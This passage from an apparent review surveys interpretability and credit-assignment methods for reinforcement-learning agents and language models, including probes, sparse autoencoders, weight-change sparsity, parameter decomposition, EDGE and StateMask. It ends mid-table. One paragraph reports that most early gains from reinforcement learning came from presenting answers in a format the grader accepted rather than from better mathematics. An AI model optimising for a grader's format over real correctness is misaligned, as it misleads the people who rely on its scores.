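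*Probes* are simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would later push a box from each square. Editing the activations to change the probe's prediction changed the agent's action accordingly in 49.3 percent of cases. Trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any of them worked raised the figure to 82.5 percent.

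In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels contain the plan. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory by hand and classified 59 as *path channels*, which hold planned moves. Another 8 hold the next action, 8 mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

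Editing the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3 percent of cases, by the more generous count. Editing the channels for the next action worked at least 98.9 percent of the time, but this result is less informative because those channels lie just before the output. Overwriting them is close to overwriting the action itself and doesn't explain why the agent chose that action.

The researchers also measured how stored information affects the number of levels solved. At each step, they erased what a channel had stored and let the network recalculate it from the current screen. Erasing the 59 path channels this way reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Stored plans therefore matter a great deal for solving levels, although the other channels also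 contribute.

This study also explains how the weights build a plan. Some convolutional filters copy activation from one square to the next in the direction of the push, which extends a path forwards from a box. Others extend a path backwards from a target. When a path runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back along it and erases it. Where two paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

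The researchers tested the erasing mechanism by making the negative activations positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1 percent of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but only 48.9 percent for channels that hold imminent ones. They also used their account of the mechanism to improve the agent. In puzzles much larger than those used in training, the activation fades before a path is complete. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag puzzles of up to 25 × 25 squares, whereas the original failed on any larger than 15 × 15.

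Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. An automatic version of their labelling found similar channels in four more networks trained from different random seeds, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. But Sokoban is very simple visually. The training puzzles are 10 × 10 grids with four boxes, and each square is a single pixel whose colour identifies its contents.

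### From a changed action to a changed return

In Sokoban, an edit that changes an agent's action may have only a brief effect. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that once they stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed and followed a better one. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so a two-step detour lowers the return by 0.2. But if the edit makes the agent push a box into a corner with no target, the level becomes unsolvable, and the agent misses the 10 points for finishing and the 1 point for placing that box. The same edit to the same channel can therefore lower the return by 0.2 points in one position and by at least 11 in another.

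Even when the return is measured directly, ablation shows whether the agent can do without a part, not how much of the result the part produced. Each layer of the Sokoban network calculates several intermediate arrays, and the researchers replaced one type at a time with its average. With any one of four types replaced, the network solved no levels. If each drop in performance were a share of the credit, these four shares would add up to 400 percent.

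### Sparse autoencoders

Inspecting every channel by hand is feasible for 96 channels but not for a large model, and it fails when features are in superposition. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to find the features automatically. It is a small extra network that turns a layer's activations h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

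ĥ = c + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₘuₘ

Each uᵢ is a direction of length 1, and each zᵢ says how active that feature is. A common way to train an SAE is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features off. In the example with two units, a good SAE would recover the three directions for ghost, pellet and wall. Researchers can then ablate or edit a feature instead of a unit. (Parameter decomposition looks for similar structure in the weights.)

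Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied an SAE to a small transformer that sorts shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket is right for each shape. The agent usually tries one rule first and switches if the game rejects the move. Tan and colleagues looked for features with at least 80 percent precision, meaning the agent chose a particular shape or bucket in at least 80 percent of the cases where the feature was active. These features covered 78.5 percent of shape decisions and all bucket decisions.

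This evidence is weaker than it sounds. When any of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51 percent of the time. The SAE was also trained to predict the agent's action scores, so it isn't surprising that its features match the agent's choices. The study did not include interventions on any feature. One feature is active when the agent opens a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. The feature is closely tied to this action, but whether the move succeeds depends on the hidden rule.

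### Features in robot policies

Most recent SAE studies of agents use vision-language-action policies, which learn mainly by imitation. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) looked for features that predict whether a robot will succeed. They recorded 500 attempts at ten simulated tasks by OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, and 51.6 percent of the attempts succeeded. Of the 30 attempts that activated one feature most strongly, 29 failed, while 28 of the 30 that most strongly activated another feature succeeded.

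These features may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the robot's mistakes. OpenVLA succeeded in 12 percent of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so any feature that responds to this scene will be associated with failure. The activations came from the first layer and were averaged over the image, which makes this explanation more plausible. Rogers and colleagues describe their results as associations and candidates for causal explanations.

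Ahmed and colleagues named features by fixed rules, checked the names on new attempts, and then intervened by holding one feature at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 types of movement in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25 percent to 92–100 percent. Random features of the same strength did not steer the arm. This is good evidence that the features can control actions, but it doesn't show that they caused the robot's failures, because an ordinary failure doesn't involve holding a feature at an extreme value.

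Task success is a harder test. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) first checked the effect of replacing the original activations with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, with no other change.

| Policy and layer | Variance explained by the SAE | Success before | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
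| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 image and language network, layer 16 | 99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action network, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE's reconstruction missed only 0.1 percent of the variance, yet the robot never succeeded when running on it. Small errors can shift OpenVLA's movements into the wrong category, and they accumulate as the robot acts. An explanation based only on the SAE's features would omit something essential to the outcome.

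Jin and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the change caused by editing a feature. In OpenVLA, weakening or removing single features that tracked events such as a grasp measurably reduced success. In π0.5, single edits to the image and language network had almost no effect, while the action network collapsed under nearly every method of choosing features. Because the collapse depended so little on which features were chosen, it is poor evidence that any of them has a particular role.

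### One set of features through reinforcement learning

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study what training changes. Feature numbering is arbitrary in separately trained SAEs, so the researchers trained one SAE on activations from 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as it learned to solve mathematical problems. Each feature therefore corresponded to the same direction at every checkpoint.

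Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were in late layers. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. Adding these features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, slightly more than the 17.5 percent that reinforcement learning achieved. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less.

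Most of the early improvement came from presenting answers in a form that the grader accepted. Longer training also improved the mathematics, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0 to 40.8 percent over 2,000 further steps.

### Whether the features are real

One criticism of SAEs is that their features aren't unique. Suppose a network represents coins and long walls in two perpendicular directions, and the two always appear together, each with a strength of 1. An SAE with separate features for them has a sparsity cost of 2. An SAE with one combined "end of level" feature reconstructs the activations equally well at a cost of √2 (about 1.41), so training favours the combined feature. The features therefore depend on which things occur together in the data, as well as on the network.

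Results also depend on how researchers fit the SAE. Swann and colleagues concluded that most features in robot policies are memorised and respond only to a few episodes or scenes. Fewer than one in 200 of their OpenVLA features were general. Ahmed and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They found many general features in the same policy after fitting the SAE to each part of the input separately instead of to an average.

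Critics also ask whether SAE features are any better than random ones. In the experiments on OpenVLA's arm movements and on the language model's formatting, random directions did not have the same effect as SAE features. The original activations are a tougher comparison. Rogers and colleagues found that a predictor gave a failed attempt a higher risk score than a successful one 81 percent of the time with SAE features and 80 percent with the original activations. The SAE hardly improved the prediction, but it made the signal easier to break down and label.

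Measuring which SAE is best is a difficult way to settle these disputes, because nobody knows a large model's true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the standard tests on language models and found that two of them could give an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. When four similar SAEs were retrained from three random seeds, a different SAE scored best each time on several tests.

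## Why single weights are hard to credit with an outcome

Unlike an activation, which changes with every observation, a weight keeps the same value for the whole game, so it seems natural to ask which weights to credit for the final score. Training already provides one answer, because it computes an adjustment to each weight after every batch of experience.

### How training spreads one return over every weight

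Algorithms that train a policy directly follow the *policy gradient*. If θ stands for all the weights and J(θ) for the expected return, its usual form is

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and Gₜ is the return from step t. The baseline b(sₜ) is usually an estimate of the state's value, so the bracket estimates the advantage. The last factor contains one derivative per weight, and each is positive if slightly increasing that weight would make the chosen action more likely. So if an agent does better than expected from some step onwards, training makes the action it took at that step more likely, whether or not the action helped.

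When a language model learns to solve mathematical problems, an episode is one written answer, and there is usually a single reward at the end. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, estimated the gradient from eight answers to each problem. Suppose two of the eight are correct and earn a reward of 1. The average reward r̄ is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The contribution of one answer to the gradient for weight i is then

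(r − r̄) × Σₜ ∂ log π(yₜ | text so far)/∂θᵢ

where yₜ is the token at position t. The model had about 1.7 billion weights, and its answers could be about 4,000 tokens long. For an answer of that length, the single number 0.75 multiplies 6.8 trillion derivatives, one for every combination of token and weight. A mistake in the middle of a correct answer gets the same 0.75 as the later step that fixed it. If all eight answers are correct, every difference from the average is zero, and no weight gets any credit for that problem.

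Policy gradient training can reinforce actions that didn't affect the outcome, but these errors tend to cancel over many episodes. Suppose an agent makes two random choices between left and right, and wins if the first is left. After a win, training also reinforces the second choice, which had no effect. But left and right are equally common as second choices in both wins and losses, so on average training favors neither. The policy gradient is therefore right on average, but it doesn't reliably show why a particular episode went well.

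Even an exact gradient does not measure how much a weight contributes. At a smooth maximum of the expected return, the derivative is zero for every weight, including essential ones. In the cart-pole controller, the derivative with respect to the gain on the pole's angle is zero when that gain is at its best value, yet setting the gain to zero makes the pole fall over. The gradient shows which small changes would improve the agent, which is enough for training.

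### Differentiating a behaviour

*BXRL* proposes to replace the return with a *behaviour measure*, which is any number calculated from the policy. To measure tailgating, for example, one could collect observations in which the agent's car is close to the car ahead and average the probability that it does something other than slow down:

m(π) = E[1 − π(slower | o)]

The set of observations is fixed, so calculating m requires no simulated driving, and backpropagation gives the derivative of m with respect to every weight. The proposal uses these derivatives to find influential training records. It does not rank the weights, but the derivatives would be an obvious starting point for doing so.

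So far this is only a proposal. The researchers rebuilt a driving simulator to support such derivatives and defined a collision measure from six hand-picked observations in which the agent's action led to a crash within two steps. They tracked this measure during training but did not implement any of the three explanation methods they describe, so it is unknown whether the derivatives would identify weights that control the behaviour.

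The measure also covers actions, not outcomes. A weight could have a large effect on the collision measure without causing any crashes, if the agent never gets into those six situations. Choosing the observations is difficult too. A measure of overtaking based on observations from 20 metres behind another car would be low for an agent that waits until it is 10 metres away to overtake.

Weights are also hard to rank because the derivatives of m depend on how a network stores its policy in its weights, even though m itself depends only on the policy.

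### Equal networks with unequal weights

A ReLU unit with one input x, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 3 × max(0, 2x) to the output. Changing the weights to 20 and 0.3 makes the contribution 0.3 × max(0, 20x), which equals the original contribution for every x. The table compares the two versions at x = 1.

| | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 20 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
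| Gradient for the incoming weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient for the outgoing weight | 2 | 20 |
| Weight × gradient, for either weight | 6 | 6 |
| Output after adding 0.01 × gradient to each weight | 6.13 | 10.00 |

The incoming weight has the larger gradient in the first version, but the outgoing weight has by far the larger gradient in the second, so the gradient fails the equivalence test as a measure of importance. Multiplying each gradient by its weight solves this problem because it gives 6 in every case.

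However, these scores add up to more than the output, so they don't divide the credit for it among the weights. In the example, each of the two weights gets 6, for a total of 12, but the output is only 6. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores in each layer add up to the whole output. If such a network had five layers, as the standard Atari agent does, its scores would total five times its Q-value.

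The last row of the table shows that training also fails the equivalence test. The two versions behave identically before the update, but the same update rule raises one output by 0.13 and the other by 4. Adam, the usual algorithm for updating language models, shrinks this difference but doesn't eliminate it, because it moves each weight by a similar amount however large its gradient is. For example, adding 0.01 to all four weights gives outputs of 6.05 and 6.20. The credit that training assigns to a weight therefore depends partly on how the network is scaled.

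The order of the units is also arbitrary, and the 512 units in the Atari network's fully connected layer have about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders. It is therefore meaningless to ask whether a particular weight is important in two agents that started from different random numbers. The question makes sense for two models trained further from the same starting model, because each weight in one has a counterpart in the other that started from the same value.

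### Units that do nothing

Some weights have no effect on an agent's play. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) defines a unit as *dormant* if its average activation, divided by the average for its layer, is zero or below a small threshold. If a unit in the Atari network's fully connected layer outputs zero on every observation, all of its parameters (up to 3,155, counting incoming and outgoing weights) have a gradient of zero, however large their values are.

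The share of dormant units in DQN agents rose steadily during training, and units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant. This is probably because the agent's learning targets depend on its own estimates and so keep changing. The number of dormant units also rose in an image classifier when the researchers kept shuffling its labels, but fell when the labels stayed fixed.

Sokar and colleagues then removed every unit they found to be dormant throughout training, and the agents performed as well as before. This is good evidence that many weights should get no credit for an agent's score, but weaker evidence about redundancy among active units. A unit that is inactive on the sampled observations could also matter in a rare situation.

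Dormant units still affect how well an agent can learn, so a weight can have no influence on the agent's current play and still be part of the reason it stopped improving. When Sokar and colleagues periodically gave dormant units new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, DQN agents scored higher across 17 Atari games. In *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), pruning dormant units raised the average score from 382 to 425 on a cart-pole task and from 368 to 491 on a walking task. That method also adds new units during training, so the benefit may not come from pruning alone.

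### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a model that can already write, so another way to look for responsible weights is to compare the weights before and after training and see which ones changed.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of ten publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning with seven algorithms. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by at most 0.00001. Between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

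The changes were spread evenly over almost all layers. To test whether changing these weights was enough, the researchers retrained the starting model with the same data and settings but let only those weights change. They did this for PRIME, which learns from the model's own answers, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The restricted models did slightly better than those trained without the restriction. With DPO, the average on a set of reasoning tests was 41.9 percent, against 40.3, and with PRIME, the average on mathematics problems was 72.2 percent, against 69.8.

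The restricted model also ended up with nearly the same weights as the first run. For PRIME, 90.5 percent matched to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. The 90.5 percent includes weights that stayed the same in the first run and were frozen in the second, which match automatically. If the subnetwork contained about 20 percent of the weights, as Mukherjee and colleagues estimate for PRIME, almost half of the weights that could change ended up differing by more than 0.00001. Matching to within 0.0001 is a weak test if few weights moved by more than that during training.

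The changes can't be summarised as a few directions either. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains, and the matrices of changes had 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum possible rank. The rank can be this high even when few weights change. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, changing only the 4,096 diagonal entries affects 0.02 percent of the weights but gives the matrix of changes full rank. Scattered changes normally have a high rank, so we can infer little from this result about what the changes do.

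Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity of weight changes mainly to training on text the model was already likely to write. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2 percent of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7 percent unchanged. So the sparsity seems to depend more on the training text than on whether the algorithm uses rewards.

### Rounding and the visible changes

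Other researchers argue that most of the "unchanged" weights received updates too small to alter their stored values. These models store their weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that an update must exceed about 1/256 of a weight to change its BF16 value, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, Adam moves the weight by about 0.000003 per step, so changing the stored value takes around 26 steps in the same direction.

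Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99 percent of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99 percent of the BF16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. (These figures cover a single step, so they can't be compared with the share of weights that change over a whole training run.) The training program kept a more precise 32-bit copy in which small updates could add up. If a program instead updates BF16 weights directly, rounding discards the small updates. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training then needs a larger learning rate.

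The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends heavily on the definition of "unchanged". A weight of 0.001 can change by 0.0000076 in BF16, which a fixed threshold of 0.00001 misses. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) used a threshold proportional to the size of the weight and found that reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 percent of weights unchanged. One of the models, DeepScaleR, had 53.8 percent unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) used the fixed threshold and reported 77.4 percent for the same model. Switching from the fixed threshold to the proportional one therefore doubles the share of weights counted as changed, from 23 to 46 percent.

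Two further results support the rounding explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also report that most of it disappeared when *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) stored the weights in 32 bits, although the model performed no better. The unchanged weights are hard to attribute to reinforcement learning itself if a different number format makes them change.

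Yet Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the whole explanation, since small updates can add up in the 32-bit copy. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in different runs. In one block of the network, about 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns, and were less common among the weights that contribute most to a matrix's main directions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the starting model steers the updates towards particular weights.

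Rounding might also produce some of this overlap. A weight of 0.002 needs only a tenth of the update that a weight of 0.02 needs to change after rounding, and the same weights were small at the start of all five runs. Even if every weight received an equal update, the visible changes would therefore appear in similar places across runs.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at gradients instead of rounded changes. For each weight they calculated the *Fisher information*, which measures how sensitive the model's own answers are to that weight:

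Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(y | x)/∂θᵢ)²]

where x is the problem and y the model's answer. They proved that the expected gradient gᵢ satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ √(average variance of the reward) × √Fᵢ

If the model solves every problem 25 percent of the time, the first factor is 0.43, so a weight with √Fᵢ = 0.01 can't have an expected gradient above 0.0043. In the paper's experiment, the 1 percent of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47.4 percent of the weights with the largest gradients, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. So the learning signal is concentrated in a small share of the weights, even if rounding exaggerates how few weights change. However, the proof concerns one step of training, and Adam's updates are not proportional to the gradient.

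### Whether a changed weight is a responsible weight

The changed weights together account for the difference between the old model and the new one, because the models don't differ in any other way. But some of the changed weights may not matter, and changing different weights might have produced the same improvement.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, chose 1 percent of a model's weights at random and trained only those. They tried 20 random selections on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all the selections matched or beat full training on mathematics and sorting tasks, although any two shared only about 0.5 percent of their combined weights. Performance collapsed only when they trained around 0.01 percent of the weights or fewer. If almost any random 1 percent of the weights can learn the task, a change in a particular weight is weak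 evidence that the task depended on it.

The sparse runs used learning rates at least 100 times higher than full training did, and they broke down more often. To explain why sparse runs can succeed, Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that only a few directions in weight space affect the policy much, and that many different sets of weights can produce movement in those directions. For one model and task, they estimated about 44 such directions. The changes can still have near-full rank, because most of the directions in which a matrix changes may hardly affect the output.

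Zhang and colleagues selected weights with high Fisher information before training and froze the rest. Training 0.1 percent of the weights achieved 85 percent of the improvement from full training, and training 5 percent achieved 99 percent. Random selections of the same size did substantially worse. The two studies used different models, and random selections may have succeeded in the first because of its much higher learning rate.

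Zhang's result also shows why useful weights shouldn't be treated as responsible for an outcome. The method finds weights through which training can easily change the model. It would select the same weights whether correct or wrong answers were rewarded, because Fisher information doesn't depend on the reward. It also fails the equivalence test, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten reduces the Fisher information of each incoming weight a hundredfold.

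Different training runs reach different solutions. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of models that had learned mathematics from the same starting point and found that the weight changes within each pair were almost at right angles in every layer. Changes at right angles can still affect the same weights, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60 percent of their changed weights, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. Runs seem to change some of the same weights, but in unrelated directions.

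When Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of a model's weights in a way that left its outputs the same, the overlap between runs disappeared. So which weights are favoured depends partly on the coordinates used to represent the model, not just on what it computes.

The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity of the updates did not consistently predict how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task was a much better predictor, explaining 71 percent of the variation in forgetting in language models and 96 percent in a small image classifier.

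A changed weight may therefore have contributed to the outcome, but the change alone doesn't prove it. One could test the weight by restoring its old value and measuring the loss of performance, but when weights are redundant, this test could show no loss for any single weight even if the changes matter together. Weights that reinforcement learning never changed may also contribute, because a model needs most of its original abilities to read a problem and write an answer, and those abilities may depend on the unchanged weights.

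### Decomposing the weights into components

Directions in the space of all the weights might be better to score than single weights. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to split a network's weights into components that each carry one mechanism. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the activations that the weights produce.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, trace the method through two versions from 2025. In *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, each component was as large as the whole network, so even a few hundred components would take up a few hundred times the network's memory. *Stochastic parameter decomposition* used much smaller components and tested them by removing random combinations. Both versions recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language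 Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model, with four requirements for the components:

- They add up to the network's original weights.
- As few of them as possible are necessary for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unnecessary ones leaves the output the same.
- Each is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when all the unnecessary components are removed at once. Suppose one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both has no effect, but removing either one alone changes the output, so the method has to count both as necessary.

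The algorithm starts by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices and a remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each *subcomponent* uvᵀ responds to one direction v in its input and writes to one direction u in its output. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, so it leaves a subcomponent with an importance of 1 unchanged and can remove one with an importance of 0 entirely, partly or not at all. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

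The algorithm chooses some of these multipliers at random and searches for others that change the network's predictions as much as possible. It runs the network with the altered weights and measures how far the predictions move from the originals. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importance scores to reduce this difference. Penalties keep the importance scores low, reduce the number of inputs on which each subcomponent is necessary, and shrink the remainder.

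This should work for the two ReLU units from earlier, because removing a subcomponent has the same effect whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 20 and 0.3. A correct importance score would therefore be the same in both networks.

### What the decomposition found and what it costs

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into subcomponents. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, were necessary for each token. Many responded to recognisable types of text, and the researchers traced how groups of them produce a pronoun or a closing bracket. They could also change the model's predictions about emotions by editing subcomponents by hand.

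The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71, where lower is better. Using all the subcomponents without the remainder gave a loss of 2.72, but keeping only the necessary ones gave between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model reached that range after 8 to 12 percent of its training. So the 2 percent of subcomponents classed as necessary leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

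The third requirement is also only partly met. The divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 when the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps to 25.3 when it ran for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks may not be desirable, but without it, the division into necessary and unnecessary parts depends on how thorough the search is.

The decomposition is also not unique. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that in two runs of the full method on the same model with different random seeds, the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. They also warn that if a network has two mechanisms for the same task, the method may keep one and lose the other, since either is enough to reproduce the output. Redundancy is therefore a problem for this method as well as for single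 weights.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that decomposing the largest language models would require scaling the method up by several orders of magnitude. Their less computationally intensive variant finds only the mechanisms that process a chosen type of input and leaves everything else in the remainder. It used about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition to isolate 1,638 subcomponents that process CSS, a language for styling web pages, in the same four-layer model. A model consisting of only these subcomponents made predictions similar to the original model's on CSS but very different ones on other languages.

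The same variant produced some of the best evidence that these components do what researchers think they do. In a larger model, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for the mechanisms that complete the Python phrases "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then completed each phrase with the other abbreviation. Predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is a stronger test than removing a component, because the decomposition had not been trained to allow such swaps. But the researchers acknowledge that such a simple association is an easy target.

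Nobody appears to have published a parameter decomposition of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Size alone shouldn't prevent one, since the standard Atari network has only a fortieth as many parameters as the decomposed language model. However, the method checks each prediction separately, so on an agent it would identify the components behind an individual action. To credit a component with part of the return, researchers would have to remove it and let the agent keep playing. The approximation might then fail, because small errors can build up over an episode, as they did when OpenVLA ran on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

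## Crediting an outcome to moments in an episode and to training experience

A Breakout agent that misses the ball may have lost the point two seconds earlier, when it moved its paddle to the wrong side of the screen. At 15 decisions a second, that is 30 decisions before the miss. A saliency map of the last frame might explain why the paddle was moving left, but it can't show whether the agent could still have reached the ball. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out that feature attribution in general can identify the features behind an action, but not how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective.

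The policy gradient credits every step with the return that followed it, including steps that had no effect on that return. To explain a particular win or crash, a method has to separate the steps that affected the outcome from the rest.

Using the agent's own estimates to credit an outcome to steps in an episode takes little computation. One method ranks steps by state value, and another by the gap between the best Q-value and the average one. Both rankings are only as good as the estimates. Value estimates also tend to change little from one step to the next, which makes it hard to single out a decisive moment.

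### Predicting the result from the steps

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, learned the connection between steps and results from recorded games. Their method needs the states, actions and rewards of many episodes, but no access to the agent's network. A recurrent network first summarises each step. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then turns each summary into a single number Fₜ. The predicted final reward is a weighted sum:

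ŷ = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w_T F_T

The weight wₜ serves as the importance of step t. In the basic version, the weights are the same for all episodes, so step 200 gets the same importance whether the ball is approaching the paddle or moving away from it. Guo and colleagues also describe a version with different weights for each episode, but used the fixed weights in their main test.

A step can predict the result without causing it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Those steps predict a loss well, but by then it may have been too late for any action to prevent it. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) also starts from prediction, training a network to predict the return from a video of the episode and then masking parts of the video to find the critical states.

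### Replaying an episode with the marked steps changed

To test whether the marked steps affect the result, Guo and colleagues changed them. They took the highest-scoring steps of an episode and found the longest unbroken run among them. They replayed the recorded actions up to the start of that run, made the agent act at random until the run ended, and then let the agent finish the game normally. If the run covers a share pₗ of the episode, and the final reward changes by a share p_d of the largest possible change, the score is

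log pₗ − log p_d

Lower scores are better. A run that covers 10 percent of the game scores −1.61 if it changes the reward by half of the maximum, and +0.69 if it changes the reward by only 5 percent of the maximum.

This test measures how an intervention changes the outcome itself, and the agent sees only frames that the game really produces. However, it changes only one block of consecutive steps, so it can't properly test an explanation that marks three separate moments. It also requires a simulator that can recreate the episode up to the chosen point.

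EDGE had the best scores in all three games in the main test. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues used each method to find the 30 steps most often critical in 2,000 wins, then forced the agent to act at random at those steps in 500 new games. The agent's win rate in Pong fell by 65 percentage points when EDGE chose the steps, and by 30 points when the best alternative method did. In two games with simulated robots, EDGE's lead over the best alternative was one or two points, which is within the variation between runs.

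Another experiment used the explanations to repair an agent. In one of the robot games, a runner has to get past a blocker, which had learned to confuse the runner by falling over. Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at the steps that EDGE marked in lost games. The runner's win rate rose by 35 points, compared with 9 to 25 points when the steps came from other methods.

### Learning which steps can be random

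Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, made the intervention part of the method. They trained a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and decides whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action. If η(π̄) is the expected return of the original agent and η(π) is the expected return of the agent with the mask, training minimises

|η(π) − η(π̄)|

while requiring a certain average rate of random actions. Without this requirement, the mask could achieve a perfect result by never intervening. The importance of a step is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action alone. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle.

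The absolute value matters when the agent plays badly. If the agent is about to blunder, a random action would raise the return, so the mask has to leave the blunder in place and mark the step as important. A mask that maximised the return would replace the blunder and mark the step as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues tried this alternative and found that it explained poorly trained agents less faithfully.

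Across ten games, the masked agent's return differed from the original by 5.17 percent on average and 14.98 percent at most. This shows that the agent could do without its own choices at all the masked steps at once. But the return is easier to preserve when the mask intervenes rarely, so the replay test is more informative. In that test, StateMask did better than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates in every game and at every reported setting.

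Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with forced random actions, this time changing 10 percent of the steps. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate in percentage points, along with the results from the original EDGE paper.

| Game | EDGE, original paper | EDGE, repeated | Better value-based method | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
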